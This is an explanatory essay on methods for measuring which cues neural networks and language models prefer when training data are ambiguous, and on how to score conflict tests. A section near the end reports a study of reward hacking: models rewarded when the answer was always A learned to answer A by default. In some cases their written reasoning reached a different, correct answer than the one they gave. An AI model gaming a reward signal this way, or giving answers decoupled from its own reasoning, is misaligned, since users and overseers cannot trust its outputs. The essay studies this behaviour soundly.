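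The same calculation can also show that a bias exists. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string held an easy cue, which a single layer can extract, and the other half held a hard cue, which needs several layers because it depends on a combination of inputs. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue matched only 80% of the time. When the cues conflict, an ideal learner would follow the hard cue, which is right at least two times in three. Unequal predictivity can't explain the network's preference for the easy cue, because it favored the hard one.

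### Varying the two separately

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built the comparison with an ideal learner into their score. Each of their examples begins as two numbers, one per cue. The numbers come from bell curves centred above zero for one label and below zero for the other, and the distance of the centre from zero sets how often the number's sign matches the label. That is the cue's predictivity. The researchers then multiply each number by a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions and by an amplification factor, and add the results:

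*x* = α_s *z*_s *w*_s + α_c *z*_c *w*_c

*z* is the number, *w* is the direction and α is the amplification. The subscript s marks the "shortcut", which is the more available cue, and c marks the "core" cue. The network receives only *x*. Raising α_s makes the shortcut a larger part of the input without making it right more often, so the experimenter can change availability without changing predictivity.

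To score a trained network, they tested it on a grid of 900 combinations of the two numbers. Its reliance is 1 if its answers depend only on the shortcut and −1 if they depend only on the core cue. They then subtracted the reliance of the best possible classifier for the same data:

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

The subtraction matters because the ideal classifier rarely weights the two cues equally. In these data the two numbers had a correlation of 0.6 within each label. With a core cue at 90% and a shortcut at 85%, the ideal classifier gives the shortcut about 0.4 times the weight of the core cue. Without the correlation, it would give the shortcut 0.8 times the weight. A positive bias means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the ideal classifier does, and even a network that relies mostly on the core cue can have one.

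When both cues were 90% predictive, networks with eight layers preferred the amplified one, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. Purely linear networks showed little, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also made one cue less available in a different way, by passing it through extra layers of random scrambling, and networks again favoured the cue that was easier to recover.

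They support this with a proof for very wide networks with one hidden layer. In the linear case, amplification does not affect which cue the network is more sensitive to. With ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero, the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and distance from zero. The distances are 1.28 for a 90% cue and 1.04 for an 85% cue, so the network would be more sensitive to the 85% cue once its amplification was more than about 1.24 times that of the 90% cue. The proof uses several approximations, including very little spread within each label, so I would not expect that threshold to hold exactly in a real network. But the result suggests that making a cue modestly more noticeable could cancel a five-point disadvantage in reliability.

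The same pattern appeared in images. The researchers drew a circle and a square in each image, used the colour of each shape to encode one of the two numbers, and made the circle up to five times as large as the square. When the two shapes were equally predictive, a ResNet-18's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's relative size. When the circle was four times as large, the bias remained even if the circle was less predictive than the square.

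They also used Waterbirds, a set of images that combines photographs of birds with land or water backgrounds. The bird matched the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflict images fell much faster than an ideal classifier's would, so they inferred that the background was more available than the bird. This inference explains little on its own, because it calls any effect that the statistics don't explain "availability". The better evidence is that the networks classified more of the conflict images by the bird when the researchers altered properties they had chosen beforehand, by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey.

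### Shape, texture and colour at equal strength

If size alone can decide which cue a network prefers, an apparent preference for colour may be mostly an effect of size. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) tested this with ten simple cues: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each picture showed two cues on a black background. They divided the 45 possible pairs into nine training sets of five classes, so that every cue appeared exactly once in each set.

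In one set, the first class might pair a blue circle with a square and the second a plus sign with a banded texture. After training a ResNet-18 on these classes, the researchers showed it a blue circle with a plus sign and recorded which class it chose. A cue's preference score was the share of its appearances in which the network chose that cue's class, averaged over all nine sets and five training runs.

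In one experiment, researchers sorted the cues into large, medium and small by number of pixels, with at least one shape, one texture and one colour in each group. The network preferred the large cues and mostly ignored the small ones. When the researchers made the large cues small and the small cues large, the preferences reversed. After accounting for size, they found no consistent advantage for shape, texture or colour.

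With pixel counts held constant, three other changes made a cue less preferred:

- More variation: the hue of the blue circle varied from picture to picture.
- More overlap: the blue circle's hue moved towards that of the green circle, which lowered the scores of both.
- Less frequent presence: the blue circle was missing from some of the pictures in its class.

Wolff and Wolff call the last of these "predictivity", but it differs from predictivity as Hermann and colleagues define it. A missing circle is a milder fault than a contradictory one, because it leaves the network with only the other cue, whereas a contradictory circle points to the wrong label. If the blue circle is present in half the pictures of its class and never appears in another class, it still predicts the class perfectly whenever it appears. Its absence from the other half does break the ambiguity, though, because only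 the other cue indicates the class in those pictures.

The finding that the type of cue stopped mattering applies to one kind of network and ten simple drawings. It is good evidence that size can create or reverse a preference, but weaker evidence that networks in general have no preference between types of cue. Another of their experiments shows that pixel count does not fully measure availability, because how much a cue varies also matters. They added to each handwritten digit a single pixel whose position indicated the class and was the same for every image in that class. When trained on ordinary digits, which vary a lot, the network came to depend on the pixel and did badly without it, although the digit covered far more of the picture. When trained only on digits that closely resembled the average for their class, it learned to use the digits.

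Equal strength in training is also not enough if the conflict set makes one cue stronger than the other. Wolff and Wolff point out that they could produce a preference for any type of cue by enlarging it in the test pictures, without changing the trained network. This is one objection to the stylised images that researchers have used to compare shape with texture. The problem won't show up in the agreement set if the cues there keep their original sizes, so the experimenter should compare the size and contrast of both cues in the training set and the conflict set.

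### Reliability affects ease of learning

Matching the cues is simpler when the experimenter can set predictivity and availability independently. This is possible by definition in synthetic data with a fixed amplification, but whether it is possible is less clear if availability means how fast a network learns the cue.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measure availability with the network's neural tangent kernel, a table that records, for each pair of examples, how strongly a training step on one changes the output for the other. From this table one can work out which patterns of labels the network learns fastest. A cue's availability is the degree to which the labels it would assign line up with those patterns:

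*A* = **g**ᵀ*K***g** / (‖**g**‖² ‖*K*‖)

Here *K* is the table, **g** is the list of labels the cue would assign, and the double bars stand for overall size. Lim and colleagues put a patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits and found that availability rose, as expected, as the patch grew from one pixel to seven by seven.

Their theoretical result makes matching cues harder. They prove that a linear network trained on clustered data learns a pattern faster when its cluster holds a larger share of the training examples. If the experimenter raises the agreement between colour and label from 80% to 95%, more examples fall into the clusters where the two go together, so colour becomes easier to learn as well as more reliable. It therefore makes sense to set the reliability of both cues first, then measure how easy each is to learn on the final training set. Lim and colleagues report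 that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present, and that how quickly a network learns a cue does not always match the cue's influence at the end of training. The measure is therefore a useful check but can't replace the conflict test.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid one of ten textures over photographs of ten kinds of object and varied the texture's reliability by changing how often it matched the object's label. They trained some networks end to end. In other runs, they kept an existing image network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The table gives the share of conflict pictures on which the answer matched the object and the share on which it matched the texture. These shares do not add up to 100% because eight other answers were possible.

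| Texture matches the label in training | Fixed network: object | Fixed network: texture | Trained end to end: object | Trained end to end: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% | 30.5% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 55.2% | 9.9% | 24.3% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 50.8% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 55.8% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% | 8.8% | 74.7% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| 100%, degraded pictures | 5.6% | 77.3% | 0.0% | 98.1% |

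The networks trained end to end followed texture when it matched only 75% of labels, even though the object always matched. This need not show a preference for texture, because these networks recognised the object in only 30.5% of conflict pictures even when texture was useless. For a network that recognises objects so poorly, texture becomes the better guide once it matches more than about 30% of labels, and the switch in the table comes at roughly that point. The classifiers on fixed networks could recognise 56.9% of objects and still favoured the object when texture matched 75% of labels, so if anything they leaned towards objects. These are rough comparisons between averages over several networks, but they show why a nominal predictivity of 100% means little for a cue that the network can hardly recognise.

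The last row of the table shows that a common shortcut, blurring or otherwise degrading the pictures, did not stop the networks from using texture, because the texture still predicted the label perfectly. Reliability late in training also mattered. When Park and colleagues gave the end-to-end networks trained with uninformative textures one pass through data with highly predictive ones, the share of texture answers rose from 6.8% to 82.7%. A count of how often each cue matches the label should therefore cover every stage of training.

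### When more data reverses the preference

The ideal learner above already knows how reliable each cue is and how to read it. A real network has to learn this from examples, and a difficult cue may not be worth the trouble when there are few of them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this idea into a prediction. They give each cue a fixed cost, the number of bits needed to learn it (a version of description length), and a running cost, the average number of bits lost per example because the cue does not predict the label perfectly. The network should use the cue with the lower total. If colour is easier and shape more reliable, the switch to shape comes when the number of training examples passes

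*N* = (extra bits needed to learn shape) / (extra bits per example lost by using colour)

Suppose that shape is always right and takes 2,000 more bits to learn than colour. If colour is right 90% of the time, it loses 0.47 bits per picture, so the network should switch from colour to shape at about 4,300 pictures. If colour is right 99% of the time, it loses 0.08 bits per picture, and the switch should come at about 25,000. An experimenter who trained on 10,000 pictures in which colour is right 99% of the time would therefore report a preference for colour, and one who trained on 50,000 would report a preference for shape, although each cue was as reliable in one experiment as in the other. In a perfectly ambiguous training set, colour loses nothing, so the network should prefer colour however many pictures it sees.

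Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on handwritten digits that the network had to classify as small or large. When a simple but unreliable colour competed with the digit's shape, networks followed the colour at first and the shape once they had enough data. Making the colour less reliable made them switch earlier. In another version, a set of small patterns in the last column of pixels was the most predictive cue but the hardest to learn, since the network had to memorise each pattern. With more data, the networks eventually moved away from the digit. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

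The theory assumes that a network uses either one cue or the other, but the networks switched gradually and used both near the switching point. Even so, when the training set is not perfectly ambiguous, a conflict score describes the network's preference only for the amount of data used. Repeating the experiment with a tenth of the data and, where possible, several times as much would show whether the preference is stable.

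### Is ease of learning a confound or the bias itself?

Few would call it a bias if a network follows the more reliable cue, but researchers disagree about whether following the more easily learned cue is a bias. Wolff and Wolff treat unequal strength as a flaw in the experiment, because it can lead researchers to attribute to a network a bias that comes only from how they drew the pictures. Dasgupta and colleagues, by contrast, define bias in terms of ease of learning. Marty and colleagues likewise equate the simplicity that networks favour with learning from few examples, and Hermann and colleagues count any excess reliance on the more available cue as bias. On this second view, making the cues equally easy to learn removes what the experiment was meant to measure.

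The objection is strongest against matching by the network's own learning speed. If speed largely determines which cue wins, then adjusting two cues until the network learns them equally fast will tend to produce no preference, whichever network is tested. Likewise, Lea and colleagues' experiment with matched discs can't show whether pigeons find hue easier than stripe angle in ordinary conditions.

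Matching by a physical measure, such as pixel count or contrast, avoids the circularity. Any remaining difference in learning speed then comes from the network. But shape and texture have no common unit. Wolff and Wolff observe that doubling the width of an object quadruples the area that carries its texture but only doubles the length of its outline. Cues matched in area differ in edge length, and it is hard to say which of the two is fair to match.

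*Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews a similar argument among psychologists in the 1940s and 1950s about what rats learn in a maze. Edward Tolman held that a rat learns where the food is, while followers of Clark Hull held that it learns a habit, such as turning right. Tolman's group trained rats in a maze shaped like a plus sign, with food either always in the same place or always after the same turn. Rats learned faster when the food stayed in the same place, and the group concluded that place learning was the more primitive disposition.

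Hugh Blodgett and his colleague McCutchan then devised what was in effect an ambiguous-cue experiment. Their rats always started from the same arm and found food in the same arm, so place and turn predicted the food's location equally well. The room was uniform except for a ten-inch reflective disc outside the maze. For the test, the experimenters moved the disc to the opposite side of the room, so that place and turn led to different arms. Place is a much less noticeable cue in such a room than in one with windows and furniture.

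Further experiments found that either place learning or response learning could dominate. According to Goodman, the outcome depended on factors such as the visual surroundings and the amount of training. Restle (1957) similarly argued in a review of the dispute, *Discrimination of cues in mazes*, that the distinctiveness of cues outside the maze affected which strategy the rats used. Whether rats are place learners or response learners therefore depends on the conditions.

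The equivalent for a network is to vary availability and report where the preference changes. An experimenter might draw the shapes at eight sizes, keep the coloured area constant, and find the size at which the network follows each cue on half the conflict pictures. The experimenter then doesn't have to decide what counts as equal availability. Readers can also compare this size between networks tested on the same pictures, because the physical differences between the cues are the same for each network.

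How much matching an experiment needs depends on what the experimenter wants to claim.

| Claim | What the experiment needs |
|---|---|
| Networks trained on pictures like these will follow colour | Training pictures typical of those in question, with no matching |
| The network follows colour more than the data justify | Equal predictivity, or a comparison with an ideal learner |
| The network favours colour over shape however one draws them | Equal predictivity and a wide range of sizes and contrasts, including some that favour shape |
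| One network favours colour more than another does | The same pictures for both networks, and controls showing that each can learn both cues |

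## Balancing the classes and scoring the conflict set

Even if two cues are equally learnable, reliable and noticeable, the conflict score can mislead when the network tends to give one label whatever the picture shows. Suppose a network ignores both colour and shape and answers 1 on 80% of pictures. How often it seems to follow colour then depends only on which conflict pictures the experimenter tests.

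| Conflict set | Answers that match colour | Apparent reliance on colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 red circles | 800 | 80% |
| 900 red circles, 100 blue squares | 720 + 20 | 74% |
| 500 red circles, 500 blue squares | 400 + 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 blue squares | 200 | 20% |

Every answer of 1 on a red circle counts as a match for colour, while on a blue square only answers of 0 count, and these make up 20% of the answers for that shape.

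### Separating the preference from the default

The experimenter needs both kinds of conflict picture and a separate rate for each. Let *p*₁₀ be the share of red circles on which the network answers 1, and *p*₀₁ the share of blue squares on which it answers 1. The first digit is the label that colour points to and the second is the label that shape points to. Then:

preference = *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁

default = (*p*₁₀ + *p*₀₁) / 2

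The preference is 1 for a network that always follows colour and −1 for one that always follows shape. A default of 0.5 means the network favours neither label. The network that answers 1 on 80% of inputs of either kind has a preference of 0 and a default of 0.8. The network in the opening example, which answered 1 for 950 of 1,000 red circles and 60 of 1,000 blue squares, has a preference of 0.89 and a default of 0.505.

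When the conflict set has equal numbers of both kinds, the default cancels out, and the share of answers that match colour is ½ + preference/2. In an unequal mix the default doesn't cancel, but the experimenter can still estimate the preference, less precisely, by computing the two rates and subtracting them. For the network above, the standard error of the preference is about 0.042 with 900 and 100 pictures, compared with 0.025 with 500 of each.

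It also helps to build the conflict set from mirrored examples, with each red circle matched to a blue square of the same size, position and background. Otherwise, a difference between the two rates could come from, say, the red circles being larger rather than from the cues.

### Why equal label counts are not enough

When a network has a strong default, unequal label counts in training are usually the suspected cause. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested image and text networks on inputs that differed more and more from their training data. The outputs tended to drift towards a constant, usually close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each label in training. The researchers traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced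 weaker activity, so the output depended mostly on constants that the network adds regardless of the input.

If 80% of the training pictures are red squares with label 1, an unfamiliar picture should push the network towards an 80% probability for label 1. A network that sampled its answers from its probabilities would answer 1 about 80% of the time, but most classifiers give the likelier label, so they would answer 1 every time.

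Equal label counts move the constant prediction to 50%, which removes the main reason for a default answer. A default is still possible, because predicting one class at 51% on every input is enough to make every answer the same. The drift toward the constant may also be weak in an ambiguous-cue experiment, because a red circle combines two familiar properties and is much less strange than the sketches and rotated digits that Kang and colleagues used. They also found exceptions to the drift, such as inputs designed to fool the network. Measuring the default is safer than inferring it from the label counts.

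### Testing a single held-out combination

Rearranging the two formulas gives *p*₁₀ = default + preference/2. A test on red circles alone measures only *p*₁₀, so it can't separate the default from the preference.

This affects the "feature-level bias" of Dasgupta and colleagues, which is accuracy on one held-out combination minus 0.5. On the film reviews, that accuracy was 19.7%. The network's preference for sentiment is 0.197 minus the rate at which it would give the same label on the other, untested combination, so it could be anywhere from 0.197 to −0.803. If the default was 0.5, which the equal label counts make plausible, the preference was −0.61. The network probably followed the word "film", but the size of the preference depends on an assumption about the default.

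A third label can help show whether a network that divides its answers evenly between two labels is using both features or guessing. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested transformers on artificial inputs with two features. The test input was a combination that the network had not seen, and its features resembled examples of two different labels. The researchers also included examples of an unrelated third label, which a guessing network would also choose. When the examples were part of the input, the network divided its answers evenly between the two relevant labels, so it was using both features. The pattern was the same whether or not the researchers showed one combination twice as often to equalise the label counts.

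Another remedy is to swap the labels in half of the training runs, so that red squares become 0 and blue circles become 1. A bias towards label 1 then inflates the colour score on red circles in one half of the runs and reduces it in the other. The average over runs is valid even with a single held-out combination, but any one network's score is still ambiguous.

### How the Matthews correlation behaves

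The linguistic bias score that Warstadt and colleagues use is a Matthews correlation, which mixes the preference with the default. To see how, take a conflict set with *n* red circles and *n* blue squares, and treat colour's label as the correct one. Then TP = *np*₁₀, FN = *n*(1 − *p*₁₀), FP = *np*₀₁ and TN = *n*(1 − *p*₀₁). Writing *m* for the default, which is also the overall rate of answering 1, the two parts of the formula become:

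TP × TN − FP × FN = *n*²(*p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁)

√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) = √(2*nm* × *n* × *n* × 2*n*(1 − *m*)) = 2*n*²√(*m*(1 − *m*))

Dividing the first by the second gives:

score = preference / (2√(*m*(1 − *m*)))

If the network doesn't lean towards either label, *m* is 0.5 and the score equals the preference. Any lean makes the denominator smaller and moves the score further from zero. A network with *p*₁₀ = 1 and *p*₀₁ = 0.6 has a preference of 0.4 and a default of 0.8. The denominator is also 0.8, so the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The inflation grows as the answers become more one-sided. With *p*₁₀ = 1 and *p*₀₁ = 0.98, the preference is only 0.02 but the score is 0.10.

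If the network gives the same answer to every picture, the preference and the denominator are both zero, so the score is undefined. Some software, including the Python library scikit-learn, returns 0 in this case, which makes the network look neutral. In a set of 2,000 pictures, a network that answers 0 on only 20 blue squares would score 0.10, while one that never answers 0 would score 0.

One argument for the correlation is that a network that seldom answers 0, but does so only when colour points to 0, is in a sense using colour very consistently. But quite different pairs of rates can give the same score. Rates of 0.75 and 0.25 also give 0.5, with no default. Dasgupta and colleagues make a similar point about training data, where the correlation between two cues has the same formula. They built training sets with the same correlation, 0.58, from different mixes of examples, and the networks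 behaved very differently on the held-out combination. Printing *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ next to the score adds only two numbers and lets readers compute whichever summary they prefer.

### What a score near zero can mean

Warstadt and colleagues interpret a score of 0 as showing neither bias. This correctly describes the answers, but several quite different networks would produce that score. The table gives the share of pictures on which each network would answer 1.

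| Network | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square | Preference | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1 on 80% of everything | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uses colour half the time and shape half the time | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Answers 1 if the object is red and square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers 1 if the object is red or square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

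A network that guesses and one that divides its answers between the cues look identical on the conflict set. They differ on the agreement set, where a network does well if it uses either cue but not if it guesses.

For this check to work, the agreement set has to be new in the same ways as the conflict set. If the conflict pictures have a forest background that never appeared in training, a network may fail on them because of the forest, and an agreement set on the old plain background would not reveal this. MSGS handles this well by pairing each group of conflict sentences with "auxiliary" sentences, built from the same new templates, in which the two cues agree. In one case, the only change is from "that school" to "the school", which makes the surface cue agree with the grammatical one. A model that fails on the auxiliary sentences has trouble with the new templates themselves, whichever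 cue it learned.

Results on the agreement set cannot distinguish a network that has learned "red and square" from one that classifies familiar pictures correctly and outputs 0 for any unfamiliar combination. Swapping the training labels can help tell them apart. On conflict pictures, a network biased towards label 0 will still output 0, while one that separates "red and square" from everything else will now output 1.

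*The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) includes a score of zero that came from a constant answer. The researchers gave three commercial models examples of made-up categories, in pictures or in words, and scored each model by its rate of generalising by shape minus its rate of generalising by colour. In one task, the model saw three objects of the same colour and shape and had to say whether a new object, which matched them in only one of the two, belonged to the category. When the researchers described the objects in words, Claude and GPT-4o answered no every time. Both therefore scored zero, but that score doesn't measure how they weigh shape against colour.

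Two other tasks in the study were more informative. One taught the model two categories, such as green cubes and yellow spheres, then tested it on both yellow cubes and green spheres. The other asked for the odd one out in a set where one object had a unique colour and another had a unique shape. Gemini 1.5's raw choices show that it almost always picked one of those two objects, so an even split between colour and shape on this task would not have meant that it was guessing. Across tasks, the models moderately favoured shape.

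### Word overlap and a one-sided conflict set

HANS, a well-known test set for language models that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, shows how much it can matter when half of the conflict set is missing. It tests natural language inference, in which a model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second (entailment). In common training sets, sentence pairs that share many words are more often entailments, so word overlap is a cue to the label. In HANS, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so in all of its conflict examples overlap points to entailment and the meaning does not.

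Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, also tested the opposite case, in which the sentences share no words. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on one collection of sentence pairs and tested them on another, SNLI. The table shows the share of pairs that each model labelled as entailment, calculated from its accuracy.

| Words shared | Correct answer | BERT: "entailment" | RoBERTa: "entailment" |
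|---|---|---|---|
| All | Entailment | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| None | Not entailment | 4.8% | 6.4% |
| All | Not entailment | 86.7% | 82.4% |
| None | Entailment | 61.6% | 77.2% |

On the third row, which is the usual test, RoBERTa seems to follow overlap 82% of the time. When the fourth row is added, its preference for overlap falls to 0.824 − 0.772, or 0.05, and its default is 0.80. BERT still has a preference of 0.25, and its default is 0.74.

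RoBERTa answers "entailment" on only 6.4% of pairs when both cues point the other way, so it does not give that answer by default. Unequal label counts cannot explain the lean either, since entailments make up only about a third of the training data. The four rates look most like the "red or square" rule, in which the model answers "entailment" if either the words or the meaning point to it. The 0.05 is a rough figure, because these are natural sentence pairs, some are mislabelled, and the two kinds of conflict surely differ in more than overlap. Rajaee and colleagues instead compare the two labels at each level of overlap, and conclude that a lack of shared words biases models against entailment. The table supports this too, as RoBERTa recognises 99.7% of entailments when all the words match and 77.2% when none do.

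One-sided conflict sets can also make attempts to remove a preference look more successful than they are. Rajaee and colleagues tried a method called product of experts, which uses a weak model to discount whatever superficial cues can predict. BERT's accuracy rose from 29.3% to 62.2% on the conflict half of HANS but fell from 98.5% to 71.6% on the agreement half, so accuracy over the whole set rose only from 63.9% to 66.9%. Most of the apparent drop in reliance on overlap came from BERT answering "entailment" less often, on 55% of all pairs instead of 85%. A second method, which trained BERT further on examples that a simpler model had failed to learn or had forgotten, reached only 55.9% on the conflict half but 73.8% overall, so ranking the two methods by the conflict half alone would put them in the wrong order.

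### Measuring preferences from ambiguous prompts

The same scoring works when a language model learns the task from examples in its prompt. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labelled texts in which two cues always agreed. For example, every text labelled 1 might be a positive film review and every text labelled 0 a negative restaurant review. The models then labelled texts in which the cues conflicted, such as positive restaurant reviews.

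The researchers took several precautions to keep the model from favouring one label by default. Each prompt had eight examples of each label, in random order, because language models tend to repeat the most common or most recent label. The labels were the digits 0 and 1, which gave no hint of the task. The researchers also calibrated the label probabilities to remove any prior bias towards one digit. Each result is an average over three sets of prompts and 1,200 test texts, divided equally between the two kinds of conflict.

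The table shows how often the answers matched the cue the dataset was built to test, such as sentiment, when it competed with an alternative cue. Davinci is the original GPT-3, and text-davinci-002 is a version trained further to follow instructions.

| Dataset's own cue | Competing cue | Davinci | Text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Average of all alternatives | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Sentiment | Films or restaurants | 56.1% | 92.4% |
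| Entailment | Average of all alternatives | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Answer to a yes/no question | Average of all alternatives | 38.2% | 73.4% |
| Toxicity of a comment | Average of all alternatives | 45.8% | 45.9% |

Doubling each figure and subtracting 100 points gives the preference. For text-davinci-002, the preference for sentiment is 0.95, and for davinci, the preference for entailment against genre is −0.77. A default cannot explain figures this far from 50%, because the two kinds of conflict are equally common. The reversal between the two models on entailment and question answering is also hard to attribute to a default, and Si and colleagues suggest that instruction training exposed the later model to similar tasks.

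The toxicity results are harder to interpret. Si and colleagues read them as a sign that the models may have no strong preference, but pooling both kinds of conflict hides whether the answers were balanced or nearly constant. When they tried to steer text-davinci-002 by adding to each example an explanation based on the competing cue, such as the gender or religion mentioned, matches with that cue rose from 54.1% to 86.5%. Explanations based on toxicity raised matches with toxicity only from 45.9% to 60.6%. The model evidently had difficulty judging toxicity in this format, so the 45.9% is unlikely to reflect an even split between two cues that it could use equally well.

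In another of their results, the model seems to have given every text the same label. On entailment, davinci followed word overlap 69.5% of the time. Explanations meant to increase its reliance on overlap instead lowered the figure to exactly 50.0%, which is what a constant answer would score. Separate rates for the two kinds of conflict would confirm or rule this out.

### Rewarding a model when the answer is always A

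Label counts are most unequal when every training example has the same label. A network that defaults to that label then solves the task perfectly. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created this situation with school maths problems, which they turned into multiple-choice questions with four options. They used reinforcement learning to reward language models for choosing the correct option. In one version of the training data the correct option was always A, and in the other its position varied. They then tested all the models on 135 new problems with the correct option in random positions.

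| Model | Training | Accuracy | Chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Position varied | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Before always-A training | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Always A | 31% | 94% |

The models' rates of choosing A suggest that they defaulted to A and had not forgotten their maths. Accuracy alone would suggest that they had. If A is correct a quarter of the time, and a model solves a share *s* of the problems and answers A on the rest, it will choose A at a rate of 1 − 0.75*s* and be correct at a rate of 0.25 + 0.75*s*. For Llama, a 94% rate of choosing A implies that *s* is 0.08 and accuracy is 31%, which matches the observed accuracy. For Qwen, the 99% rate implies an accuracy of 26%, which also matches. The default therefore accounts for nearly all of both models' answers.

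The models' written reasoning is evidence that the ability survived. Another model, Qwen2.5-3B, reached the correct number in its reasoning but chose a wrong option on 19% of the test problems, and never did so after training with varied positions. A language model that judged the reasoning put the 19% figure at 66%. In one example, the model correctly calculated a price difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, but answered A.

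Susceptibility varied widely. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, although always answering A would have earned the same reward. The study used fairly small open models, with at most 14 billion weights, so its results do not show how the largest current systems would behave.

Mishra and colleagues also used a mirrored test to check whether an answer reflected content or position. They asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. With the harmful option in position A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it in 84% of 50 attempts after always-A training, compared with 4% before. When the researchers swapped the options, it never chose the harmful one. Testing only the first order would have suggested that the model had acquired a preference for violence. A further 200 training steps on maths problems with varied answer positions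 only partly reduced the position bias. The model still chose the harmful option 70% of the time in position A and never in position B.

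## Keeping particular words from giving the answer away

Balanced labels and a two-sided conflict set do not prevent lexical leakage, because a network that has only memorised certain words can still give the "grammatical" answer on both kinds of conflict example.

### A verb list that looks like grammar

Suppose an experimenter tests whether a network prefers to classify sentences by tense or by the presence of the word "the". In training, every sentence labelled 1 has a past-tense verb and contains "the", and every sentence labelled 0 has a present-tense verb and lacks "the". The only past-tense verbs are "slept", "ate", "sang" and "drove", and the only present-tense verbs are "meow", "run", "jump" and "swim". A network can fit these data by memorising a label for each of the eight verbs, without learning that the first four have anything in common.

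The conflict set has equal numbers of past-tense sentences without "the" and present-tense sentences with it. The table shows how often the answers match tense for one network that has learned tense and two that have learned only the list. When a verb is not on the list, one of the two list-learning networks answers 0 and the other answers based on whether the sentence contains "the".

| Verbs in the conflict set | Learned tense | List, otherwise answers 0 | List, otherwise follows "the" |
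|---|---|---|---|
| All from training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% from training, 20% new | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| All new | 100% | 50% | 0% |

If the test used only training verbs, the experimenter would report a complete preference for tense in all three networks. A single-cue control with the same verbs would not help, because a network could pass it with the list alone. The mixed set is nearly as misleading, since 90% looks like a strong preference with a little noise. Scoring old and new verbs separately would reveal the problem.

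### How words leak the label

The list works because the training and test sentences share their key words. To prevent this, the experimenter can split the verbs into two groups before writing any sentences, and use one for training and the other for testing.

The words around the verbs matter too. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) gave recent language models a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that shared many of its words but had a different meaning. The models' internal activity for the first sentence was often closer to their activity for the third than to their activity for the paraphrase. This was less common in the later layers but did not disappear. A test sentence that repeats most of a training sentence may therefore get the same label just because they share words.

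Sentences can also share a template, a fixed frame with slots for different words. If the main verb is always the fourth word, as in "The cat was sleeping", a network can check the fourth word for "-ing" without being able to find a main verb. Testing new verbs in the same template would not reveal this, so the test also needs templates that put the main verb elsewhere.

Some words appear more often with one label than with others. In SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that Rajaee and colleagues used for testing, 2,368 training pairs containing "nobody" are labelled "contradiction" and only 13 have another label. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried to correct thousands of such imbalances at once by giving some training examples more weight. To spread "nobody" evenly over SNLI's three labels, each of the 13 pairs would need about 364 times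 the weight of each contradiction pair (2 × 2,368 / 13).

The reweighting reduced the average imbalance over 3,866 words in SNLI from 0.057 to 0.040, where 0 means that every word is equally common with each label. But networks trained on the reweighted data were still more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label. A network without pretraining showed the same pattern, so pretraining can't be the only cause. Word pairs may be part of the explanation, because their average imbalance rose from 0.059 to 0.122. An experimenter who generates sentences from templates can avoid much of this by using each ordinary word equally often with both labels.

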